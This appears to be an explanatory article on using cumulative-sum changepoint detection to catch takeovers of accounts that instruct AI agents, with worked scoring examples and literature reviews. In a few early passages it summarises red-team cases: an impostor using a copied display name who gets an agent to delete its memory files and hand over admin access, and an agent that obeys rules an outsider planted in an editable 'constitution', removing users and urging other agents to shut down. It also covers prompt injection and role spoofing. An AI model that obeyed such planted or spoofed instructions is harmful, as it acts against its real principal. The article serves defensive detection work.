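# Changepoint detection for AI agent instructions that depart from a principal's usual pattern

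## Why a valid instruction can still be the wrong one

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that detects when a stream of data starts following a new pattern. Its best-known method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control in the 1950s, where inspectors wanted to know that a machine had slipped out of adjustment before it spoiled a whole batch. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions using tools such as email, files or payments, and its principal is the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from. A principal's instructions also form a stream with a pattern, and that pattern can change because somebody else has started writing them.

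Most of the protection around an agent consists of checks on single instructions. An instruction is valid if it arrives through an authenticated account and falls within that account's permissions, so a thief who has the principal's login can keep sending valid instructions. A takeover is a period in which someone other than the principal issues instructions through the principal's account. Because the usual checks may not detect a takeover, the remaining evidence is the pattern of instructions, including what is requested, how often, at what hours and in what mixture.

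### Three separate questions

Authentication checks who sent an instruction, using a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string of characters that software issues at login and then accepts in place of the password). Authorisation checks whether the account may make the request, using a list of permissions, such as a payment limit. Neither check establishes whether this particular principal would make the request. Judging that requires a record of the principal's past requests, and the answer is a matter of degree.

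The checks can give any combination of results. A manager who approves a large bonus at midnight from a hotel may pass the first two checks and look very unusual on the third, yet still be within her rights. An employee who requests the same forbidden folder every month fails authorisation even though the request is typical for him. An unusual instruction is therefore evidence of a takeover, but not proof, and the evidence is often weak.

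*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts, file systems and access to a Discord chat server. One attacker changed a Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the attacker and the agent had already talked, the agent checked the permanent user ID, found that it did not match the owner's, and refused. The attacker then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and inferred ownership from the display name and the tone of the conversation. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings when asked, and the attacker was able to reassign administrative access.

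That was a failure of authentication. The owner's real account had sent nothing, and checking the user ID in every channel, which Shapira and colleagues propose as a partial remedy, would have exposed the impostor. If the attacker had logged in to the owner's real account, the ID would have matched in every channel. Changepoint detection is meant for cases like this, in which the identity check succeeds.

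### How valid instructions go wrong

The most obvious way a valid instruction can be wrong is that someone sent it using a stolen session or token. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that any person or system that obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Theft can also be quick. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who did this with a team of AI agents. Newer protocols tie a token to a secret key on the holder's device, which stops many thieves from using a stolen token, but not one who works from the principal's own machine.

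Shared logins are probably a more common problem. NIST says people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, the fixed strings that let one program call another. Sharing also makes changepoint detection less effective. If two colleagues have always used one account, its normal pattern is a blend of both, and either can pass as "the principal" without trying.

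A principal may also send an instruction under threat. Stronger authentication doesn't help, because it only confirms that the principal sent it. The same is true of deception, as when a manager believes a forged message from her director and sends the instruction herself. In both cases the only signs of a problem, if there are any, are what the principal asks for and when.

Finally, a wrong instruction can reach the agent through text it reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as the case where instructions in outside content influence an agent even though the content's source has no authority to direct it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a mismatch in which the attacker starts the action but the agent carries it out with the user's authority. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman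 and colleagues (2026) found that injected text posing as the user's own message succeeded more than 95% of the time against several frontier models in test environments. The text need not look like an attack. Shapira and colleagues report another case, in which an agent kept a link to a shared "constitution" that an outsider could edit. The outsider later added rules, and the agent acted on them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down.

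### What the standards leave out

Work on identity standards for agents has focused on the first two questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out plans for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence and asked the public how to identify and authenticate agents, limit their permissions, log their actions and contain prompt injection. None of their questions concerns whether an instruction fits the habits of the account that sent it. The closest is a proposal to track where user prompts come from to help judge risk, but if an attacker took over a principal's account, the prompts would still trace back to that account.

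*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. By November 2026, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of those comments and a request for more. "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten protocols, regulations and guidelines and found that authentication is the most mature part of the field, but that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. They argue that current mechanisms verify credentials, such as tokens or certificates, but not the intent behind the next action. Their argument concerns hijacked agents, but it also applies to hijacked principals. Among other things, they propose building the detection of abnormal behaviour into credential checks, so that a hijacked agent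 loses its access. That would require a record of past behaviour, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current agent deployment frameworks do not maintain behavioural baselines across sessions.

Corporate security teams have watched for abnormal behaviour on ordinary accounts for years. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes systems that learn what is normal for each person, device or service and flag departures, such as someone opening a dataset for the first time or working at an hour when she almost never does. It calls this the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. In principle, the idea extends easily to the instructions a principal gives an agent, but there appears to be no published field trial of a sequential detector on such instructions, so much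 of the evidence has to come from similar data streams.

### A week in which every instruction passes

In a hypothetical firm with 10,000 such accounts, a finance manager's agent receives 20 instructions from her account each working day. Her role lets her pay approved suppliers up to a limit, change suppliers' bank details and export records. On Wednesday morning, a thief with her session token begins to send some of the day's 20 instructions, deliberately staying within every limit. The figures below are illustrative.

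| Kind of instruction | Ordinary week | Week of the takeover | Within permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier | 40 | 31 | Yes |
| Prepare or send a report | 25 | 17 | Yes |
| Sort or answer email | 20 | 16 | Yes |
| Look up a ledger entry | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Export supplier or customer records | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Total | 100 | 100 | |

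No row contains anything forbidden, and a reviewer who read any single instruction would find a task that finance managers do perform, but the mix of instructions has changed. Exports and changes of bank details normally make up 5% of instructions, or one a day. In this week, the account sends one on Monday, one on Tuesday, six on Wednesday and seven on each of the last two days.

A rough calculation shows why a detector should accumulate evidence across instructions and days. Suppose that the firm has 10,000 manager accounts, all used like this one, and that each instruction independently has a one-in-twenty chance of being an export or a change of bank details. The firm then sees about 10,000 such instructions on a normal day, so an alarm on each of them would be useless. Six or more from one account in one day would happen by chance about once in 3,000 account-days, which would still flag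 about three innocent managers every day. Twenty or more from one account over three days would happen by chance less than once in a hundred billion such periods. Combining Wednesday's evidence with Thursday's was therefore worthwhile, even though real instructions come in bursts, especially at month-end, which makes the true odds much less extreme, and a patient thief would change the mix of instructions by less.

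### One odd instruction and a lasting shift

A monitor might look for anomalies or changepoints. Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, define anomalies as temporary departures from the normal pattern and changepoints as persistent shifts in the distribution of the data. A point anomaly is a departure at a single moment, such as when the finance manager pays for a new office building on Monday and spends the rest of the week on routine invoices. Wednesday morning in the table is a changepoint, because the instructions come from a different mixture from then on.

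A takeover may be temporary. Chen and Wu use the term "collective anomaly" for a short run of abnormal data that then reverts to normal. *Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes how to model such an episode as two changepoints, one away from the usual distribution and one back to it. The first matters far more to the firm, because an alarm that sounds after the thief has left may help the investigators but comes too late to stop the transfers.

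A limit on single instructions can stop one enormous transfer but will miss twenty modest requests that are strange only in combination. A detector that adds up evidence across instructions can find those twenty requests, but it offers little protection against a thief who needs only one instruction, so it cannot replace payment limits.

Writing style is also weak evidence of who wrote a single prompt, though fifty prompts together may be good evidence. *PromptPrint* (2026) tested whether people can be identified from the prompts they write to language models. Style scores for genuine and impostor prompts differed by almost one standard deviation on average, but the method ranked the right author first only about 25% of the time, because people write differently when they ask for code than when they ask for facts. Checking a prompt against one known account is easier than picking its author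 out of many, but this inconsistency makes that check less reliable too.

### Watching the principal, watching the agent

It also matters whether the monitor reads the principal's instructions or the agent's tool calls. One instruction ("settle this month's supplier invoices") may lead an agent to make dozens of tool calls, and most published work on agent monitoring looks at those calls. Monitoring them can catch a malfunctioning agent and reveal changes that rule checks miss. In *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), for example, a simulated agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% without a single violation. But it is hard to tell from tool calls whether the agent has changed or the person instructing it has.

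Monitoring the principal's instructions addresses the second possibility directly, and can do so before the agent acts. But if an agent mistakes text on a malicious web page for the user's instruction, the log of the user's instructions contains no new entry, so a detector that reads only this log has nothing to score. Injected text reaches the detector only if it comes through the principal's account, for example when another program with access to the account passes it on as a request. To catch other injections, a firm also has to monitor the agent's actions.

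A detector for the finance manager's account would start from a baseline, a statistical description of the instructions that the account normally sends. It would give each new instruction a score, which tends to be higher when the instruction fits the baseline badly. A routine invoice would score low, and a change of bank details would score higher. The detector would subtract a fixed amount from each score and add the result to a running sum, so that ordinary work keeps the sum near zero. On Monday and Tuesday the sum would rise a little and fall back. From Wednesday it would mostly climb, and the detector would raise an alarm when the sum reached a preset threshold. The alarm would mean that the pattern had probably changed. That also happens when a manager takes over a colleague's suppliers, so whoever responds has to find out why it changed, perhaps by asking the finance manager to confirm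 recent requests through a separate channel.

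## Turning instructions into a baseline and a score

A detector adds up numbers, so someone has to decide which properties of an instruction to record and how to score its fit with the account's history. Later steps cannot recover evidence that these choices leave out.

### What to record

On Wednesday morning, the agent receives a request from the finance manager's account to change a printing company's bank details. Software can describe the request by its words and short phrases, its style (sentence length, punctuation, the share of nouns) or its meaning. It usually represents meaning with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Other features describe the action, including the tool the agent will need, the recipient, the amount of money and the time of day.

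Whether an amount is unusual depends on the history it is compared with. A $9,000 invoice is unremarkable among all of a firm's invoices, but less so from a supplier that normally bills about $5,000. Large bills vary by more dollars than small ones, so it helps to work with logarithms. If the logarithms of this supplier's invoices have a standard deviation of 0.3, the new invoice is ln(9,000/5,000)/0.3, or about two, standard deviations above the supplier's norm.

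Some of these facts appear only once the agent acts. "Settle this month's supplier invoices" contains no payee or amount, so the monitor has to link the instruction to the tool calls that follow, and ordinary logs often lack that link. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that audit logs and execution traces cannot, in general, show which grant of authority (a "delegation") an action belonged to. If two delegations overlap, several ways of dividing the actions between them fit the same log. Monitoring software gives each chain of calls a trace label. In two of the paper's three simulated workflows, grouping events by this label recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events.

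Their remedy is a gateway that labels each tool call as it happens. The minimal record has seven fields: the time, an event ID, a delegation ID, the user, the agent, the tool and a standardised action such as "read" or "share". In a small test deployment, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. But one delegation can cover many instructions, so a firm that wants to score them separately would also need to record an instruction ID, the payee and the amount.

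### Two ways to score an instruction

The log-likelihood ratio compares two explanations of an instruction. Let p₀ be the probability of the instruction under the account's baseline, and p₁ its probability if an intruder sent it. The score is ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive when the instruction fits the intruder better and negative when it fits the principal better. If instructions are independent, the sum of their scores is the log-likelihood ratio for the whole series, so this score suits a detector that keeps a running sum.

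A novelty score needs only the baseline. The monitor first computes the instruction's surprise, −ln p₀, which is large when the account rarely sends such instructions. It then subtracts the average surprise of the account's past instructions and divides by the standard deviation of those past surprise values. This puts predictable and erratic managers on the same scale, where 0 means the instruction is as surprising as the account's average and 1 means it is one standard deviation more surprising.

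The table applies both scores to the finance manager's account, using only the kind of task. The ordinary share of each kind comes from her normal week. The intruder's shares are a guess the firm's security team might make from earlier thefts.

| Kind of instruction | Ordinary share | Intruder's share | Log-likelihood ratio | Standardised novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier | 40% | 25% | −0.47 | −0.80 |
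| Prepare or send a report | 25% | 12% | −0.73 | −0.09 |
| Sort or answer email | 20% | 13% | −0.43 | 0.24 |
| Look up a ledger entry | 10% | 17% | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Export records | 3% | 15% | 1.61 | 3.10 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2% | 18% | 2.20 | 3.71 |

For the change of bank details, the log-likelihood ratio is ln(0.18/0.02), or 2.20, because the intruder is nine times as likely as the manager to make this request. The request's surprise is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. The account's average surprise is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the standardised novelty is (3.91 − 1.45)/0.66, or about 3.7.

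The log-likelihood ratio averages −0.31 per instruction over a normal week and +0.47 over the intruder's mix. If both models are correct and differ at all, the average is below zero before a takeover and above zero during one. Standardised novelty averages zero over a normal week and 1.17 over the intruder's mix.

Novelty can be scored without guessing what a thief will do, but it reacts just as strongly to harmless oddities. Suppose the manager asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement party, and such requests make up one in 200 instructions whoever is in control. The log-likelihood ratio is zero, since the request is no evidence either way, but the standardised novelty is about 5.8, well above that of the fraudulent change of bank details. The log-likelihood ratio is misleading when the guess about the intruder is wrong. The guess in the table is close to what the account sent from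 Wednesday onwards, which makes the method look better than it should. A thief who only paid false invoices would score −0.47 each time, which is stronger evidence for the manager than the manager's own instructions give on average.

Forensic linguists face the same choice when they ask whether a suspect wrote a text. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) point out that a method using only the suspect's own texts cannot produce a likelihood ratio, because it does not estimate how likely the text would be if someone else had written it. The numerator of their log-likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if the suspect wrote it, so the ratio's sign is the opposite of the detector's.

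That estimate requires a suitable comparison group. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, report an earlier test in which a verification method was 92% accurate on chat logs when it compared them with other people's chat logs. Accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the comparison texts were business emails or academic articles. A firm that scores the wording of agent instructions should therefore compare them with other employees' instructions to agents rather than with its email archive.

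### Scores that exaggerate

A threshold for standardised scores should come from the account's actual scores, not from the normal distribution. If novelty were normally distributed, a score of 3.7 would occur about once in 10,000 instructions. In the finance manager's ordinary work it occurs twice a week, because 2% of her instructions change bank details.

Adding scores together can also exaggerate the evidence. Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, adds up a log-likelihood ratio for each word or punctuation mark. Barlow and colleagues found that many of the totals lay between 50 and 100 and that one exceeded 3,300. On their scale, a properly calibrated score of 4 means that the text is 10,000 times likelier under one explanation than under the other. They attribute the high totals to repetition, because each recurrence of a habit is added as if it were new evidence. Ten nearly identical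 requests to pay ten invoices would inflate a total in the same way.

The standard correction, calibration, fits a curve to scores from pairs of texts whose authorship is known, so that the scores match real frequencies. It requires pairs by the same author and pairs by different authors, and few firms have records of genuine takeovers. Barlow and colleagues' best alternative multiplies the score by the number of words that occur only once in the text, divided by the text's length, which lowers the scores of repetitive texts. It beat calibration in about 45% of tests. No one appears to have tried it on instructions to agents.

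### New accounts

A new account has no history to compare with. If changes of bank details will eventually make up 2% of a manager's instructions, there is still a 67% chance that none appears in her first 20. A baseline that used only the observed frequencies would then give such a change a probability of zero, and the first request for one would be infinitely surprising.

A common solution is to start from the average mix of instructions for people in the same role. Suppose the firm gives this average the weight of 50 real instructions, one of which (2%) is a change of bank details. After the person's first 20 instructions, with no such change among them, the estimated share is 1/(20 + 50), or 1.4%. After 1,000 instructions, the role's average hardly matters. If a thief is already inside the account during these first weeks, the thief's instructions become part of the baseline, which is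 a reason to rely on the role's average for longer where the stakes are high.

A principal's wording becomes predictable sooner than the frequency of their rare tasks. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 users in *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They separated the task in each opening prompt from the phrasing around it and found that people settled into a limited set of phrases within a few sessions. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a firm that gives its staff a new agent may need a new period to learn the baseline.

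Habits also seem to last. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by 6–10%, while the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times larger. This supports keeping a separate baseline for each account, though the manager's baseline will still need updating when her job changes.

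### How well prompts identify people

The most direct evidence on wording comes from *PromptPrint*, which also used WildChat. The researchers kept only the first prompt of each conversation, because people tend to pick up a chatbot's vocabulary as they go on. Their dataset has 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 users, with a median length of 98 characters. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the users to serve as impostors. They split each remaining user's prompts into 16 for training, two for tuning and two for testing.

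The researchers measured identification, which means picking a prompt's author out of the roughly 828 known users, and verification, which means deciding whether a prompt comes from a known user. Verification is closer to a detector's job. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine prompts as often as it accepts impostors' ones, and guessing gives 0.5. The separation d′ is the distance between the average genuine and impostor scores, in standard deviations. The AUC is the chance that a random genuine prompt scores higher than a random impostor's.

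| Features | Right author ranked first | Equal error rate | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and meaning combined | 64.2% | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| Wording | 63.0% | 0.381 | 0.671 | 0.623 |
| Meaning | 52.4% | 0.464 | 0.159 | 0.536 |
| Ten measures of style | 24.9% | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.276 |

Wording identified people better than meaning did, and combining the two helped only slightly. Verification was much weaker than identification. Even the best verifier, which used wording alone, wrongly rejected 38% of genuine prompts when its threshold was set to accept 38% of impostors' prompts. When the threshold was set to accept only 1% of impostors' prompts, it accepted 16.6% of genuine ones. A separation of 0.671 is useful only to a detector that accumulates evidence over many prompts.

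Style has the largest d′ in the table, but this is misleading because d′ ignores which average is higher. The AUC of 0.276 means that impostors usually scored higher than genuine users, when they should have scored lower. The researchers attribute the poor identification to people's inconsistency, but the way they scored impostors probably explains much of the large d′.

They compared each genuine prompt with its own author's profile, but compared each impostor's prompt with all the known profiles and kept the highest score. With hundreds of profiles, one is likely to match closely by luck, especially when each profile is only ten numbers. If the 828 similarities were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A thief in the finance manager's account has to resemble her in particular, so the equal error rate of 0.381 is probably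 too pessimistic for a detector that watches one account.

### Reasons the results may be too good

Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier. *PromptPrint* does not mention splitting prompts chronologically or removing near-duplicates. If the researchers split each user's prompts at random, a test prompt may come from the same afternoon and project as a training prompt. A real detector has to learn from past prompts and judge later ones, so a fair test would train on each user's earliest prompts.

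Recurring topics are a related problem. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, revealed a cluster of WildChat conversations devoted to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Anyone who pastes the same long template every time is easy to recognise, whatever their personal style. Hicke and Tomlinson found many prompts with identical templates in a later version of WildChat, although most date from after the period *PromptPrint* covers. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) describes how such overlap between training and test data can make a system look better than it is.

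The paraphrasing test also suggests that topic matters. Replacing a fifth of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms hardly changed identification accuracy, while having a language model rewrite the prompts completely reduced it from 64.2% to 42.9%. That is still more than 300 times the rate expected from guessing, which undercuts the researchers' conclusion that a person's fingerprint lies entirely in surface wording and vanishes under paraphrase. What survives a paraphrase is mostly the subject. Topic is legitimate evidence for a detector, since a thief may well ask about different things. But it is also the evidence most likely to disappear when the principal starts a new project, and a thief who can read the account's history can easily copy it.

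Finally, the "users" are scrambled internet addresses. WildChat required no accounts, and its creators noticed that some people's addresses changed even during a conversation. People in an office may share one address, and one person may appear under several. *PromptPrint* treats these errors as noise that makes identification harder, which would mean that true performance is better than measured. That may be right for shared addresses, but a short-lived address can also contain just a few days of work on one task, which makes identification easier. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded addresses with more than 161 conversations as probable shared networks, whereas *PromptPrint* selected users starting with those who had the most prompts.

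Because of these problems, the accuracy of a wording check on a single account is unknown. Measuring it would require chronological prompts from verified accounts, along with prompts from impostors attempting the same tasks.

### When an AI drafts the instruction

Many principals now let an AI tidy up or write their messages, which may remove much of the evidence of authorship in the wording. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained authorship classifiers on people's original writing and then had a small language model rewrite other messages by the same people "for clarity and professionalism". The accuracy of a neural classifier that relies mainly on style fell from 81.5% to 15% for blog posts and from 71.3% to about 19% for workplace emails. Commercial assistants had a similar effect, and asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped little. Accuracy fell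 much less when the assistant corrected only grammar and spelling. A simpler classifier, based on short sequences of letters and words, was less affected by the rewriting, but its accuracy still fell from 81% to 42.5% for blog posts and from 93.8% to about 65% for emails.

With 20 bloggers, the neural classifier identified the author every time when given eight original posts together, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at around 50% as more posts were added. Any detector that relies on accumulating evidence could have a similar limit.

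Malik and Awan's experiment resembles a case where a principal starts using an assistant after the baseline is complete. The change in style could set off a false alarm. If the principal has always used an assistant, the baseline mostly describes the assistant's style, which a thief can reproduce by using the same assistant.

A thief might also ask an AI to imitate the principal. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o samples of people's emails, text messages and tweets and told it to rewrite other texts in their style. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, though with the least confidence for emails. They seem to have succeeded partly because the model's vocabulary was more varied than a real person's. The result is only mildly reassuring. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the difference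 in vocabulary would shrink if the principal also wrote with an AI. The tweet test also gave the methods about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of disputed text, far more than a typical prompt contains.

### What a thief has to ask for

Features of the action may be better evidence than writing style, at least against theft, because a thief can easily change his style but has to send the money somewhere new. These features also stay the same when an AI assistant rewrites the instruction, since an assistant that changed the payee or the amount would be useless.

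For the thief who only pays false invoices, the kind of task gave each payment a log-likelihood ratio of −0.47. Suppose the monitor also checks whether the supplier's bank details changed in the past two days. If they did for one in 200 of the manager's payments but half of a thief's, a recent change adds ln(0.5/0.005), or 4.6, and the payment's score becomes about 4.1. The two numbers can safely be added because the second compares payments only with other payments, so it already takes the kind of task into account. This avoids the double counting that inflated LambdaG's scores.

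The simplest features of this sort are per-entity novelty baselines. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, for example, uses separate records of each person's and device's habits. These baselines flag pairs that have never occurred together, such as a person and a database, and volumes far from the entity's own average. In the study's simulated company, the system missed thefts of unusually large amounts of data until it kept a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day. It then caught 29 of 39. The simulation assumed ideal logging, however. On real login records from a single source, the study's detectors found the activity of a team of hired attackers only once when limited to ten false alarms a day.

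The baseline should include how often each account does something for the first time, because this is common for some accounts. If one in 50 of a manager's payments goes to a new payee, another new payee has a surprise of ln 50, or 3.9. The surprise is 6.9 for an account that pays a new supplier only once in 1,000 payments.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, borrowed similar features from payment-fraud systems, including flags for an email recipient or file that does not appear in normal use. They tested the features on 12,000 artificial interactions with agents, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The tool's name alone scored 0, and features of the prompt alone scored 0.57. Features that tracked actions over several turns, including the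 novelty flags, scored 0.76, close to the full system's 0.81. But the researchers designed these features around the same attack patterns they wrote into the data, and they compared recipients and files with one shared profile rather than with each account's own history. The results show that a tool's name means little without its target, but they do not show how well such flags would work on a real principal's account.

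Action features are less useful against a spy. Someone who wants to read the documents that the manager reads every day doesn't need a new payee or an unusual tool, and may reveal himself only by reading more of them than the manager does or by reading them at different hours.

### The privacy cost of a profile

A baseline of someone's wording can also be used to identify that person elsewhere. *PromptPrint* warns that people may not realise that routine prompts can identify them. For example, an employer could compare an employee's baseline with an anonymous complaint. If the baseline leaks, the employee can't replace her way of writing as she would a password, and a thief could use the stored examples to imitate her.

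Removing names from a prompt history doesn't make it anonymous, because the prompts themselves can contain sensitive information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined the personal details people disclosed to chatbots in the WildChat conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some users revealed private information even though they had agreed to share their chats and the dataset concealed their addresses.

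A firm can reduce the risk by storing counts and averages instead of full prompts, and by deleting the text after calculating the score. Mishra and Sharad's gateway records only facts about each action, so it does not need to inspect prompts. Such records can still reveal when an employee works and whom she deals with, but they are less useful for identifying her outside the firm. Since wording may add little when an AI has drafted the instruction, a firm could reasonably start with features of the action and add wording only if tests on its own accounts show a clear benefit.

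## How a cumulative-sum detector works

Once each instruction has a score, the detector combines the scores over time. CUSUM lets recent evidence of a takeover build up without letting months of ordinary work cancel it out. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954, building on a test that Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s for a simpler problem.

### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test chooses between two explanations of a series of observations, and uses only as many observations as it needs. Suppose that a single sender, either the finance manager or an intruder, sent every instruction in a series. The test adds up the log-likelihood ratios as the instructions arrive. It picks the intruder if the total reaches an upper limit and the manager if the total falls to a lower limit. Otherwise, it continues with another instruction.

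The firm sets the limits by choosing how often it can tolerate each mistake. For a 1% chance of wrongly accusing the manager and a 10% chance of wrongly clearing an intruder, Wald's formulas give an upper limit of about ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 and a lower limit of about ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.3. On the manager's account, two changes of bank details and a ledger look-up have log-likelihood ratios totaling 4.9, so the verdict would be "intruder". Five supplier payments in a row total −2.35, so the verdict would be "manager".

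A takeover doesn't fit this set-up, because the manager sends the early instructions and the intruder sends the later ones. If the test clears the manager on Monday, it ends and can't detect an intruder who takes over on Wednesday. If the firm dropped the lower limit and kept adding scores, the manager's negative scores would offset the intruder's positive ones. The manager's instructions score −0.31 on average, so after 400 of them, about a month's work, the total would be near −124. The intruder's instructions average +0.47, so it would take about 264 of them, or 13 working days, to bring the total back to zero.

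### Page's restart

Page's solution was to start a new test whenever the old one comes out in favour of normal operation, and to set the lower limit at zero, so that a restart follows as soon as the total turns negative. This gives a running sum, W, which starts at zero. When instruction t arrives, with content x, the detector updates the sum:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

The added term is the instruction's log-likelihood ratio, where f₀ is the baseline and f₁ is the intruder model. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold, h. A change of bank details would raise the manager's sum from zero to 2.2, and five supplier payments would then bring it back to zero. If a second change and an export immediately followed the first instead, the sum would reach 6.0.

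*Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Michèle Basseville and Igor Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, explains the sum another way. For each past instruction, we suppose that the takeover began there and add up the log-likelihood ratios from that point on. W is the largest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative. CUSUM therefore tests every possible starting point at once, yet the firm needs to store only one number per account.

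### The reference value and the threshold

A firm that has no model of the intruder can use standardised novelty scores instead. If z(t) is the score of instruction t, the update becomes:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The detector needs the reference value, k, because ordinary novelty scores average zero, so a plain sum of them has no tendency to fall. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains that this sum's variance grows with every observation, so the sum tends to move further from zero even when nothing has changed. After 400 independent scores, its standard deviation would be 20. Subtracting k from each score gives ordinary instructions a negative average, and the floor then keeps the sum close to zero.

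The choice of k also determines what size of change the detector finds best. Bourazas recommends setting k to half the expected rise in the average score. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a takeover would raise their mean from 0 to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a score z is then exactly z − 0.5, so the two versions of CUSUM are identical when k = 0.5. A score is evidence of a takeover if it is above 0.5 and evidence against one if it is below. If a takeover raises the average score by less than k, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on a chance run of high scores.

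The threshold h sets how much evidence the detector requires. Under the same assumptions, a sum W of 4 means that the instructions since the best-fitting starting date are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under a takeover as under the baseline. A takeover is still not 55 times as likely as ordinary work, because takeovers are rare and W reflects the most suspicious of many possible starting dates. A long enough run of ordinary work will eventually reach any threshold. Raising h makes these false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real takeovers.

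### A worked example

In the following invented stream, the principal sends four instructions and an intruder sends the next four. The detector uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Instruction | Sender | Score | Score minus k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Principal | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Principal | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Principal | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Intruder | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
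| 6 | Intruder | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 7 | Intruder | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | Intruder | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The first two instructions would take the sum below zero, so the floor keeps it at zero. The third is slightly unusual and raises the sum to 0.6, and the fourth cancels most of that increase. From the fifth instruction, the intruder's first, the sum rises at every step, and it passes 4 on the eighth. Four moderately high scores in a row cause the alarm. No score in the stream exceeds 3, and the principal's third instruction scored higher than the intruder's second.

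### Dating the change

After an alarm, the firm needs to know when the change happened to decide which payments to check. The usual estimate is the instruction after the sum's last zero. In the worked example, the last zero came at instruction 2, so the estimate is instruction 3, but the change actually came at instruction 5. The estimate is early because the principal's third instruction happened to score high, and the sum had not quite returned to zero when the intruder took over.

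*Change Detection Algorithms* shows that the estimate is the most likely starting date, but here it is only slightly more likely than the true date. The "score minus k" column adds up to 4.1 from the third instruction onwards, 3.5 from the fourth and 3.9 from the fifth. Under the normal model, the scores are therefore e⁰·², or about 1.2, times as likely if the change came at the third instruction as if it came at the fifth. If a change did occur and all eight dates were equally likely beforehand, the third instruction would have a 30% chance of being the true start and the fifth a 25% chance.

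The estimate can also be too late. If a thief begins with a few routine payments, the sum may stay at zero during them, and the last zero then comes after the takeover has begun. A late estimate is worse than an early one because the firm might never check the thief's first instructions, whereas an early estimate only adds some innocent instructions to the review.

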